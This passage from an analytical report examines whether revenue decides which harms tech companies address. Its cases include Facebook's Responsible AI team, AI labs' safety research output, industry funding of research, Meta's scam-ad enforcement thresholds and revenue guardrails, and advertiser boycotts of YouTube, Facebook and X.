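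In the suicide project, a model scanned viewers' comments on live videos and alerted trained reviewers if the person streaming seemed to be in danger. The reviewers could then ask local emergency services to check on that person. Several people had already livestreamed their suicides, and the project helped Facebook respond to the bad press. The former researcher called it "more of a PR stunt". Facebook disputed this but did not publish the model's accuracy or how many checks turned out to be real emergencies, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

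The projects differed in more than their effect on engagement. Anyone can recognise a suicide on live video as an emergency, but a liking for sad posts is an uncertain sign of depression. It was also unclear how best to help these users. In the 2026 trial described earlier, hiding toxic posts from people made them more anxious and depressed, so a cautious manager might have wanted more evidence before changing the feeds of vulnerable users. But the researcher thought leaders had to decide whether Facebook should optimise for engagement when someone was vulnerable. Facebook could find no record of the proposal, so his memory is the only evidence of why it stalled.

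The polarization task force also shows that pressure was not always enough. Facebook faced heavy criticism over divisive content in 2018 but still dropped most of the task force's proposals. Much stronger pressure succeeded in 2026, when Meta settled claims that its apps had harmed children. *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to block teenagers from both apps after two hours a day. *Statement on Meta’s Landmark Settlement with the US Government* (Stonelake, 2026) lists other changes, including overnight restrictions, fewer notifications and an optional chronological feed. Stonelake, a former Meta director who has sued the company, notes that Meta made these concessions after years of litigation and with a federal trial already under way.

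The table compares the five cases. The ratings of pressure and cost are rough judgements.

| Harm | Outside pressure | Likely loss of engagement | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in AI models, 2018 | Strong | Small | Made it the team's top priority |
| Livestreamed suicide | Strong | Negligible | Leaders pushed the project |
| Melancholy posts shown to people who may be depressed | Weak | Moderate | Proposal stalled |
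| Polarization from recommendations, 2018 | Strong | Large | Dropped most proposals |
| Teenagers' heavy use, 2026 | Very strong | Large | Accepted limits in a settlement |

All five fit the claim, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Four come from one article, whose author had already concluded that growth explained Facebook's choices. It is also easy to rate pressure as "strong" when the rater already knows that the company acted.

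### Other reasons to work on bias

Bias may simply have been easier to measure than polarization. Isabel Kloumann, one of the team's first members, brought with her an early version of a tool for measuring bias. The team developed it into Fairness Flow, which compares a model's accuracy across groups, for instance by checking whether a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with one accent than another. Researchers studying polarization have to follow people's opinions over time and work out what changed them.

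But the former researcher said his team did measure polarization, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. Fairness was difficult to measure because engineers had to choose among four definitions that could conflict. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), written by Facebook staff including Quiñonero and Kloumann, acknowledged that few methods for making algorithms fair had been "stress-tested in real-world systems".

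Another explanation is that US law already banned discrimination in housing ads, but no law banned a polarizing feed. Obeying the law is a good reason to act, but the law is also a form of the outside pressure that critics describe. The housing law also explains only part of the team's work. At the September meeting, Zuckerberg asked about the models that moderate content, and that law does not forbid content moderation that treats conservatives badly.

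Facebook was also slow to fix the problem that the law did cover. ProPublica revealed in 2016 that housing advertisers on Facebook could exclude African Americans from seeing their ads. Nearly six years later, in June 2022, the Justice Department announced a settlement that required Meta to change its ad delivery. Meta's delivery system could skew who saw an ad even when the advertiser's choices didn't. If an advertiser targets an audience that is half women, but Meta's models predict that men will click more and 70% of the showings go to men, the system has introduced a gap of 20 percentage points. Meta had to build a system to reduce such gaps by race, ethnicity and sex, and let an independent reviewer check the results.

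The penalty was $115,054, the most the housing law allowed. Meta earned about that much from ads every 32 seconds in 2022, so the fine can hardly have influenced its decision. The prospect of a trial and years of court supervision probably mattered more. The Justice Department later said the supervision would last until June 27, 2026.

Housing discrimination is also a serious harm. HUD alleged that white users more often saw homes for sale, while minority users more often saw homes to rent. Work on this problem was worthwhile, though critics who call bias a distraction can give the impression that it was not. But the seriousness of housing discrimination doesn't explain why Facebook gave no team a mandate to deal with another harm. The company's efforts against bias were also limited. When Hao published her article in 2021, fairness testing was still largely optional, including for the teams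 that ran the news feed and the ads.

### What became of the team

Meta (2022) announced in June that it was breaking up its central AI organisation, moving most of the work to the product groups and Responsible AI to a team called Social Impact. That September, Fortune (2022) reported that Meta had disbanded a separate group, Responsible Innovation, whose roughly two dozen engineers and ethics specialists had advised product teams on possible harms. Meta said that it remained committed to the group's aims and would find new roles for most of its members, though not necessarily all.

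Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Kaur reported for Reuters, citing The Information, that most of the staff would move to the group building generative AI, which produces text and images. Others went to AI infrastructure. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said that the team's members would continue to support responsible AI across the company and that the change would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs", according to The Decoder.

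TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* quotes outside analysts, none of whom had inside knowledge. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University thought the team may not have contributed enough to revenue, or that Meta may have been preparing to comply with new laws and had less need for ethical advice from its own staff. Kashyap Kompella, who runs an analyst firm, saw some sense in putting ethics staff closer to engineers but said a company still needs a separate group to oversee risk.

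Kompella's distinction matters because of how companies set targets. A specialist inside a product group can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix, but is also likely to report to a manager whose targets are for growth. In 2023 Meta was cutting costs across the company and needed AI experts for a new product, which may fully explain the break-up. Still, Meta did not keep a central team with the authority its founding members had wanted.

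### What AI companies publish about safety

Chatbot makers publish many research papers, so outsiders can see which harms they study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. It divided credit for papers written by authors from several institutions, which left 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

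Strauss and colleagues used an AI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for keywords on areas they considered high-risk once a product is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers dealt with any of these areas. The researchers argue that companies prefer to study a model in the laboratory before release and have commercial reasons not to publish research on harms from products they already sell.

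The universities did little better, at 6%. Converting the counts into rates makes the comparison clearer.

| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Persuasion, addiction, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |

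Relative to total output, companies published about a third as much as universities on misinformation and twice as much on accuracy. The accuracy result fits well with the claim that revenue decides which harms get attention, because paying customers notice a chatbot's mistakes, so work on accuracy can pay for itself. The result for persuasion and addiction does not fit, although these are the topics closest to engagement. Companies published little on them, but so did universities, and the company figure represents only six papers, so one more would have put companies slightly ahead.

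Universities may neglect these topics because they lack the data. Only the company that runs a chatbot can see how people use it over months. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give vetted researchers access to these usage records, much as banks must report suspicious transactions. The keywords also miss some relevant work, because a paper about lonely people growing attached to a chatbot might use none of them. And companies may study a harm without publishing the results.

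Besides money, Strauss and colleagues name "x-risk" ideology as a cause, meaning a concern with existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Researchers with that concern would study how to control a model before its release even if nobody stood to profit. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did (16% against 12%), the opposite of what we would expect if revenue simply crowded out safety research.

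Advertising is an especially weak explanation for these results because OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on ad revenue in those years. A better test would be whether Google and Meta avoided research on persuasion more than OpenAI and Anthropic did, but the published counts for each harm combine all five companies. The counts also end in March 2025, before chatbots carried ads at scale.

### Company influence on outside research

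Outside researchers could study the harms that companies ignore, but many depend on those companies for money or data. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry, which funded university research for decades. The tobacco industry's research council spent most of its money on work unrelated to the effects of smoking, and its lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Some of the science it funded was good, but the industry could steer the field by choosing what to fund, without asking anyone to falsify a result.

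Abdalla and Abdalla looked for technology company funding among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be traced, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards directly from a large technology company. All but one had some financial tie when student funding and past jobs were included. But direct funding was just as common among AI professors in general (48 of 83, also 58%). The companies evidently funded AI research of every kind, and these figures don't show that they singled out ethicists.

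Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need grants will drift towards questions that funders like. Counting grants can't show whether that happened. They do not say that the companies meant to distort research, and they concede that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and lawsuits forced the tobacco industry to release internal documents that have no equivalent for technology companies.

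*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through a job, funding or joint work. Only 20% of the papers disclosed such a tie anywhere in the text.

Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which often tests how individuals respond to false headlines. They were scarce in research on how platforms themselves shape what spreads. This pattern fits the claim that revenue decides which harms get attention, because teaching users to spot a false headline costs a platform less than changing its ranking. But papers on mental health had ties about as often as the average, although that subject is just as awkward for the companies. Bak-Coleman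 and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies changed scientists' interests or chose scientists whose interests already suited them. Meta also funded the 2020 election experiments on its own feed ranking, which it is unlikely to have done if its only aim was to keep attention on users.

Companies have more direct control over their own researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone". Reuters, which published the story in December 2020, reported that the phrase came from a manager reviewing a paper on recommendation technology. The manager added that the authors need not hide from real challenges. Google also required researchers to consult its policy and public relations staff before taking up certain sensitive subjects.

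The best-known dispute of this kind began a few weeks earlier. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices in their training text. Google already used such models in its search engine. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

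Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had submitted it for review only a day before their deadline. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google had often approved papers at short notice. Google also objected to an email from Gebru criticising its efforts to hire and support women. In February 2021 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author of the paper, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

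Google had paid both women to study bias for years, so it did not object to the subject itself. The conflict over the paper began when they criticised a technology the company was putting into its main product. Facebook was similar, in that bias was an acceptable topic but ranking was not. However, no public document shows that anyone at Google considered engagement or advertising revenue when deciding about the paper, and the quarrel over how the company treated its staff makes Google's motives harder to judge.

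### What would count against the claim

The clearest counterexample to the idea that revenue decides which harms get attention would be a company that spent heavily to fix a harm even though the fix reduced engagement and nobody outside the company was complaining. Facebook's decision in late 2017 to show fewer viral videos is a partial example. It was costly and reduced the time people spent on the site, but Facebook was under intense criticism at the time and hoped that people would value the service more in the long run.

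Meta also went further than its housing settlement required. It announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the new delivery system to ads for jobs and credit. Federal law bans discrimination in those areas too, so Meta may have been trying to avoid another lawsuit.

The claim would also be in doubt if staffing followed the severity of harms more closely than it followed pressure. Researchers would need a measure of severity that the company had not written itself, because a company can rate a profitable harm as minor, and Meta ranked scams low internally. Sudden changes in pressure would allow a cleaner test. When advertisers start a boycott, for example, the harm is much the same as the week before, so any rush to hire safety staff must have another cause.

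## How revenue limits enforcement: scam advertising at Meta

Scam advertising is the best-documented case of a company weighing enforcement of its own rules against revenue, because Meta's staff quantified both. Their figures come from internal documents that Reuters reported on in November and December 2025. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, published by the Pulitzer Prizes, reprints the articles. Readers depend on the reporters' choice of what to quote, which Meta calls selective.

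In late 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. That is four or five for each of the more than 3 billion people who use Meta's apps daily. These ads earned the company about $7 billion a year. A broader estimate that included ads for less obvious scams, illegal gambling and banned products came to 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.

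### Which scams came first

In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem that made for a bad "user experience". In a document that year, staff admitted to a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection. Meta told them to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce engagement and revenue.

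Staff wrote down a commercial reason for this priority. A brand can move its advertising budget elsewhere, while a defrauded user costs Meta very little. The same priority could also be defended on grounds of harm, since a famous face probably draws in more victims.

Meta soon stopped prioritizing impersonation scams. By early 2023 it had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It was also putting so much computing power into virtual reality and AI that safety staff were told to limit their own use and just "keep the lights on". General cost-cutting had removed a safeguard that advertisers wanted, so concern for advertisers can't fully explain Meta's decisions about enforcement. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the company had since substantially expanded its staff working on scam ads.

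By 2025, Meta had given scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. That score can't be compared directly with the 2022 rating, because the 2022 rating was about users' experience and the 2025 ranking was about danger to the company. Fraud and pressure from regulators had both grown since 2022.

### What a 95% threshold implies

Before an ad auction, Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Suppose 1,000 advertisers each score 90%. If the scores are accurate, about 900 of the advertisers are scammers and 100 are honest, and Meta bans none of them.

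The OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, treats the case as a failure of AI systems. In the example, however, the model worked perfectly, and the people who set the threshold let the scammers stay. A better model would put more scammers above the 95% threshold, but Meta could also catch more by lowering it.

If a company can only ban an advertiser or leave it alone, it should ban when

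chance of fraud × cost of missing a scammer > chance of honesty × cost of a wrongful ban

At a 95% threshold, 0.95 times the harm from a missed scammer equals 0.05 times the harm from a wrongful ban. A wrongful ban must therefore count as 19 times as harmful as a missed scammer (0.95 ÷ 0.05). If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%.

There are good reasons to set the threshold for banning an advertiser well above 50%. A small shop may get most of its customers through Instagram, and a mistaken ban could ruin it. But a company that counted only its own costs would set the threshold higher than one that also counted scam victims' losses.

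### Penalty bids

In 2024 Meta introduced a third option, which it calls "penalty bids". Likely scammers who score below the ban threshold must pay more to win an ad auction. Reuters did not report the size of the penalty, so suppose Meta halves a suspect's auction score. Suppose also that the suspect's ad has a 4% chance of a click and that the best honest rival scores $0.10 per showing.

| Suspect's bid per click | Without the penalty | With the score halved |
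|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | Wins and pays $2.50 | Loses to the honest rival |
| $6.00 | Wins and pays $2.50 | Wins and pays $5.00 |

Meta sells fewer scam ads and charges more for the rest, which offsets part of the lost revenue. This price penalty works like a tax on fraud, with the proceeds going to Meta. It drives out the least profitable scams first, because a swindler who takes $50,000 from each victim can easily pay double for a click.

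Stone said the policy was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue. If so, Meta lost a little money on the policy, which is evidence against the suspicion that it was simply a way to profit from fraud.

Penalty bids also change what the 95% threshold implies. Meta is no longer choosing between a ban and doing nothing, so the ratio of 19 needs adjusting:

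cost of a wrongful ban ÷ cost of a missed scammer = 19 × (share of the scammer's harm that remains under the penalty) ÷ (share of the honest advertiser's loss that the penalty avoids)

If the penalty prevents half of a scammer's harm and does an honest advertiser 20% of the damage of a ban, the ratio is 19 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 12. If it prevents only 20% of the harm and does half the damage, the ratio is about 30. Working out how Meta weighs honest advertisers against victims therefore requires both of those figures as well as the threshold. Meta would also lose the extra income from suspects who stay if it banned them, which further complicates the estimate.

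### More strikes for bigger spenders

Meta was also slow to ban advertisers it had already caught. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

Part of that gap may exist simply because large advertisers run more ads. An advertiser that runs 50,000 ads will collect 500 strikes if Meta flags 1% of them, while a small one with eight strikes may have run only twenty ads. A limit on the rate of violations would treat both fairly. Rob Leathern, who once ran Facebook's business integrity work, similarly proposed in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) that Meta could drop the agencies that bring in advertisers if their violation rates stay above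 a threshold.

Meta's size does not excuse its handling of Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules on deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties with Tengze. A Reuters reporter who looked for Tengze's registered headquarters found that the address did not exist.

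Meta loses a lot of revenue when it bans a large advertiser. Four fraudulent campaigns that it removed in 2025 had been earning it $67 million a month.

### A budget for lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers had a revenue guardrail, an internal limit on how much revenue its actions could cost Meta. For the first half of that year, the limit was 0.15% of total revenue. Meta's revenue for the half-year was about $90 billion, so the limit came to about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious," and noted that honest ads blocked by mistake would also count towards the limit.

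Every six months, Meta earned $3.5 billion from scam ads that its staff thought carried "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. The guardrail of $135 million was less than 4% of that sum. The team could remove more than 4% of the ads without exceeding it, because another advertiser usually takes the empty slot. If replacements brought back 80% of the money, the team could remove $675 million worth of scam ads, or 19% of the total, before losing $135 million.

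Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support this. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives decided to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. If nothing replaced the lost ads, Meta would lose about $2.7 billion per half-year at 7.3%, or 20 times what the 0.15% figure allowed. Meta must therefore have expected honest ads to replace nearly all of that revenue, been willing to exceed the 0.15% figure, or doubted that it would meet the target. Still, the manager running the work treated the figure as a constraint.

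The later targets were 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027, so Meta planned almost no improvement in the final year. Because the targets are shares of Meta's growing revenue, the dollar amount can stay high even if Meta meets them. At the revenue pace of the third quarter of 2026, 6% is about $15.5 billion a year, close to the $16 billion estimated for 2024.

Staff compared this income with the likely penalties. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, and noted in November 2024 that the $3.5 billion earned every six months almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". At $7 billion a year, Meta would earn back a $1 billion fine in 52 days. Meta would not lose the whole $7 billion by removing the ads, however, because honest ads would replace some of them. If they replaced 86% of the revenue, removal would cost about $1 billion a year, and a $1 billion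 fine would change the decision only if it were imposed every year.

According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy. But the plan executives took to Zuckerberg focused on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. Meta also chose not to verify all advertisers' identities unless a law required it, as Taiwan's did.

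### The China team

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's sales to these companies reached $18.4 billion in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of the money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It also estimated that roughly a quarter of all such ads on its platforms came from China.

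Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, which share their accounts with smaller ones, so Meta often does not know who the advertiser is. It also gave the large agencies' ads special protection. When Meta's systems flagged one, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

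In 2024 Meta set up an anti-fraud team for China. In the second half of that year, the share of Chinese ad revenue that came from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%. At 2024 sales, a drop of ten percentage points equals about $1.8 billion a year. According to a document from late 2024, the team was then asked to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025 the share from banned ads had risen back to about 16%.

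Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. According to Lazarus, it admitted 4,000 of them, worth $240 million a year in advertising, about half of which broke Meta's rules. Stone said Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024 because of this misconduct.

Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had asked for. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure but told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone also said that the teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud. Meta could sensibly have moved staff from one country's scams to the worst scams worldwide without readmitting the agencies. According to one document, it readmitted them to "unlock" revenue.

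In February 2025, managers gave up trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of those from other countries and aimed instead to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said they did this to focus on the harms that posed the highest risk to users.

In May 2025, Meta staff discussed 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, most of them covered by ad agencies' special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, after checking that the ad growth staff did not object. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that these figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

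The staff also expected the advertisers to return through other accounts, so closing more accounts might have achieved less than the figures suggest. Even so, Meta abandoned a method that had halved the problem within months. That is what we would expect if financial interests weaken safeguards, and technical difficulty does not explain it.

Companies can earn advertising revenue without being as lenient as Meta. Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired to study the Chinese market, found that TikTok was stricter and that Google required thorough identity checks.

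Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested the system in November 2025. He told three small agencies that he meant to break Meta's rules, and all three sold him access to ad accounts. Two of the accounts came from Meta's leading Chinese partners. His ads offered a return of 10% a week, which compounds to about 14,000% a year, and reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's AI tool for improving ads suggested ten new versions, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He did not use them. One reporter's test can't show how often this happens, but the tool evidently did not detect an obvious scam before suggesting new versions.

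### Meta's general defence

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had made it to check its planned spending on safety and later found that it included many legitimate ads. He would not give a corrected number. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* quotes the company as saying that it fights scams because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them. The company also said the documents show its efforts to measure the problem but not all it does to stop it. If legitimate ads inflated the estimate, the dollar amounts calculated from Meta's targets are also too high. A corrected estimate would not affect the guardrail or the exchange about Chinese agencies.

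Meta's main evidence of progress is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% worldwide in the 18 months before November 2025. It also said it had removed more than 134 million scam ads that year. Meta may well have reduced the number of scams that users notice, but reports can also fall because people stop making them. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages. Those reports were not about ads, but users who get no answer when they report messages may also stop reporting ads.

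Reports and revenue also seem to measure different things. Meta's target for 2025 was to cut the share of its revenue that came from prohibited ads by 28%, from 10.1% to 7.3%, which is half the percentage fall in user reports. Someone who enjoys an illegal casino has no reason to report its ads, and a victim of a slow investment fraud may take months to realise there is anything to report.

Platformer compares Meta's removals with the 415 million scam ads Google removed in 2024 and suggests that Meta is doing worse. Removal counts are weak evidence of how well either company is doing, because a platform that attracts more scams has more to remove. Outsiders have few better measures. One is to search Meta's public ad library, but Meta has made the results less reliable by deleting the scam ads that regulators were likely to find there.

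### Lawsuits and investigations since the leak

In December 2025, the US Virgin Islands attorney general became the first attorney general to sue Meta over scams on its platforms, according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*. The Consumer Federation of America followed in April 2026 with its *Class Action Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), which seeks damages and Meta's illegal profits on behalf of residents of Washington, DC. Santa Clara County sued in May under California's false advertising and unfair competition laws (*Complaint*, 2026).

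These cases do not yet add much independent evidence. Santa Clara's argument that Meta deliberately capped its own enforcement rests mainly on documents reported by Reuters, according to Quartz (2026). Rhode Island's suit, filed on October 22, 2026, draws on the same reporting but adds examples, such as an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state wants penalties, the return of Meta's profits from the ads, and a court-appointed monitor.

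Meta has done well against private plaintiffs. A federal judge dismissed, for now, two proposed class actions over investment scams that had cost people nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. The judge ruled that federal securities law barred the claims, but did not decide whether Meta had behaved properly. In another case, Meta told an appeals court that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

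MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that Meta's defense against the Consumer Federation relies on Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Meta's AI tools may weaken this defense, because a company has a weaker claim to immunity for material it partly wrote. Rhode Island alleges that Meta helped to create some of the scam ads.

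The most important official finding so far is the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission preliminarily found that millions of scam ads had been shown billions of times in the European Union, and that Meta had failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post such ads in bulk. It relied on Meta's answers to its questions, complaints passed on by Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, and public evidence, so its findings did not depend on the leak alone. It also said that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports, which is hard to reconcile with a 58% fall in user reports.

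The finding is not final, and Meta can still contest it. Meta "firmly" rejected it, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Based on 2024 revenue, the maximum would be $9.9 billion, nearly ten times the largest fines Meta's staff had expected, although the Commission could impose a much smaller fine.

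## When advertisers demand safeguards

Advertising can also give a company a reason to add safeguards. A baby food maker does not want its ad to run before a terrorist recruiting video, and it can spend its money elsewhere if that happens. A platform that depends on cautious brands may therefore act against harmful material it would otherwise have left alone. YouTube's rules became stricter after 2017, which suggests that advertising does not only weaken safeguards.

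### How brand safety becomes a rule

Brand safety is advertisers' demand that their ads not appear beside content that could damage their reputation. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to write common brand safety standards, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). GARM defined a "floor" of content that no ad should support, such as terrorist propaganda. It sorted milder treatments of the same subjects by risk, and each brand could choose its limit, so a maker of war games might accept violence that a toy company avoids.

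To apply such a standard, a platform writes definitions, has reviewers label examples, and trains a model on the labels. The model scores each new post or video. If a video fails, the platform can remove it or just stop showing ads on it, which is called demonetising. Demonetising is enough to protect the brand, but the video stays up, and the platform can still recommend it to people who will see ads on whatever they watch next.

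Advertisers also avoid some content that harms nobody. A careful report from a war zone may fail a brand-safety test that a polite video full of false medical advice might pass.

### YouTube after 2017

In February 2017 The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on extremist videos. The British government suspended its YouTube ads in March, and AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson soon did the same. Google apologised and promised stricter rules and more staff.

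In April 2017 YouTube stopped showing ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. In January 2018 it raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. Videos on channels below these thresholds stayed online. The thresholds measure popularity rather than harm, though they left YouTube with fewer channels to check. YouTube said that 99% of the channels affected by the 2018 rule had earned less than $100 in the previous year, so it gave up very little revenue.

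Other changes did protect viewers. In December 2017 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said YouTube had removed more than 150,000 violent extremist videos since June and that Google would have over 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules. Advertisers weren't solely responsible, because European governments were demanding the same thing after a series of terrorist attacks. Advertisers' influence is easier to see in February 2019, when Disney and Nestlé paused their ads because predators were leaving comments on videos of children. Within about ten days, YouTube announced that it would turn off comments on most videos featuring children.

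The advertisers' withdrawal in 2017 did not visibly hurt Google's finances. Alphabet's revenue grew 21% in the second quarter of that year, and YouTube's ad revenue rose from $8.2 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018. YouTube wanted the large budgets that brands still spent on television, so it may have acted more to win future advertisers than to recover lost ones.

### The Facebook boycott of 2020

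In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, civil rights groups including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July. More than 1,000 companies joined the campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit. Facebook's share price fell 8% on June 26, when the consumer goods company Unilever said it would stop advertising there. The same day, Zuckerberg announced a wider ban on hateful ads and said Facebook would label posts that broke its rules but were left up because they were newsworthy.

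He conceded little more. According to The Information, he told employees that Facebook would not change its policies "because of a threat to a small percent of our revenue". Facebook had over 9 million advertisers, and the 100 largest supplied only 16% of its revenue that spring. If half of that spending had stopped for one month, Facebook would have lost about 2.7% of a quarter's revenue (16% × ½ × ⅓), or less if other bidders filled the empty slots. Its third-quarter revenue was 22% higher than a year earlier. The pandemic had moved a lot of shopping online, so we can't use that growth to measure the boycott's cost, but the cost was evidently small.

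In September, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed with GARM to use common definitions of harmful content and to accept outside checks on their brand-safety controls. Advertisers gained more from the agreement than the civil rights groups did, because it mostly concerned where ads appear.

### Advertisers leave Twitter

Twitter depended much more on big brands. Fortune describes it as heavily reliant on blue-chip companies and puts its 2021 ad revenue at $4.5 billion. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, laid off about half the staff and readmitted many banned accounts. Daniel Hickey and colleagues found in a 2025 *PLOS ONE* study that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher in the months after the purchase than before it.

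X, as Musk renamed the company, later alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising in November and December 2022 and that dozens more cut back, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. Others left in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. Fortune (2026) reports that he has since apologised, calling his comment the "worst and dumbest" thing he had posted.

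X now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, whose filings disclose X's ad revenue. It was $2.3 billion in 2023, $1.7 billion in 2024 and $1.8 billion in 2025, according to Ground News' *SpaceX filing*. Ad revenue in 2024 was 62% lower than in 2021. In the first half of 2026, it fell 18%, from $870 million to $710 million, according to a quarterly report cited in Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business*.

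Weaker moderation can't explain the whole fall. Musk's own posts put brands off, and the layoffs hit the sales teams that looked after them.

X tried to win advertisers back. In 2023 it hired Linda Yaccarino, a former head of advertising at NBCUniversal, as chief executive, and it gave brands tools to keep their ads away from posts containing words they chose. It also promised not to place ads next to posts it had labelled hateful. But it did not restore Twitter's old moderation rules. Advertisers have little power over an owner who, like Musk, controls the company and is willing to lose billions of dollars.

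### The legal fight over boycotts

In August 2024 X sued the WFA and several advertisers, accusing them of illegally conspiring to withhold billions of dollars. The WFA closed GARM within days, saying it lacked the resources to fight. X added more brands to the suit in 2025.

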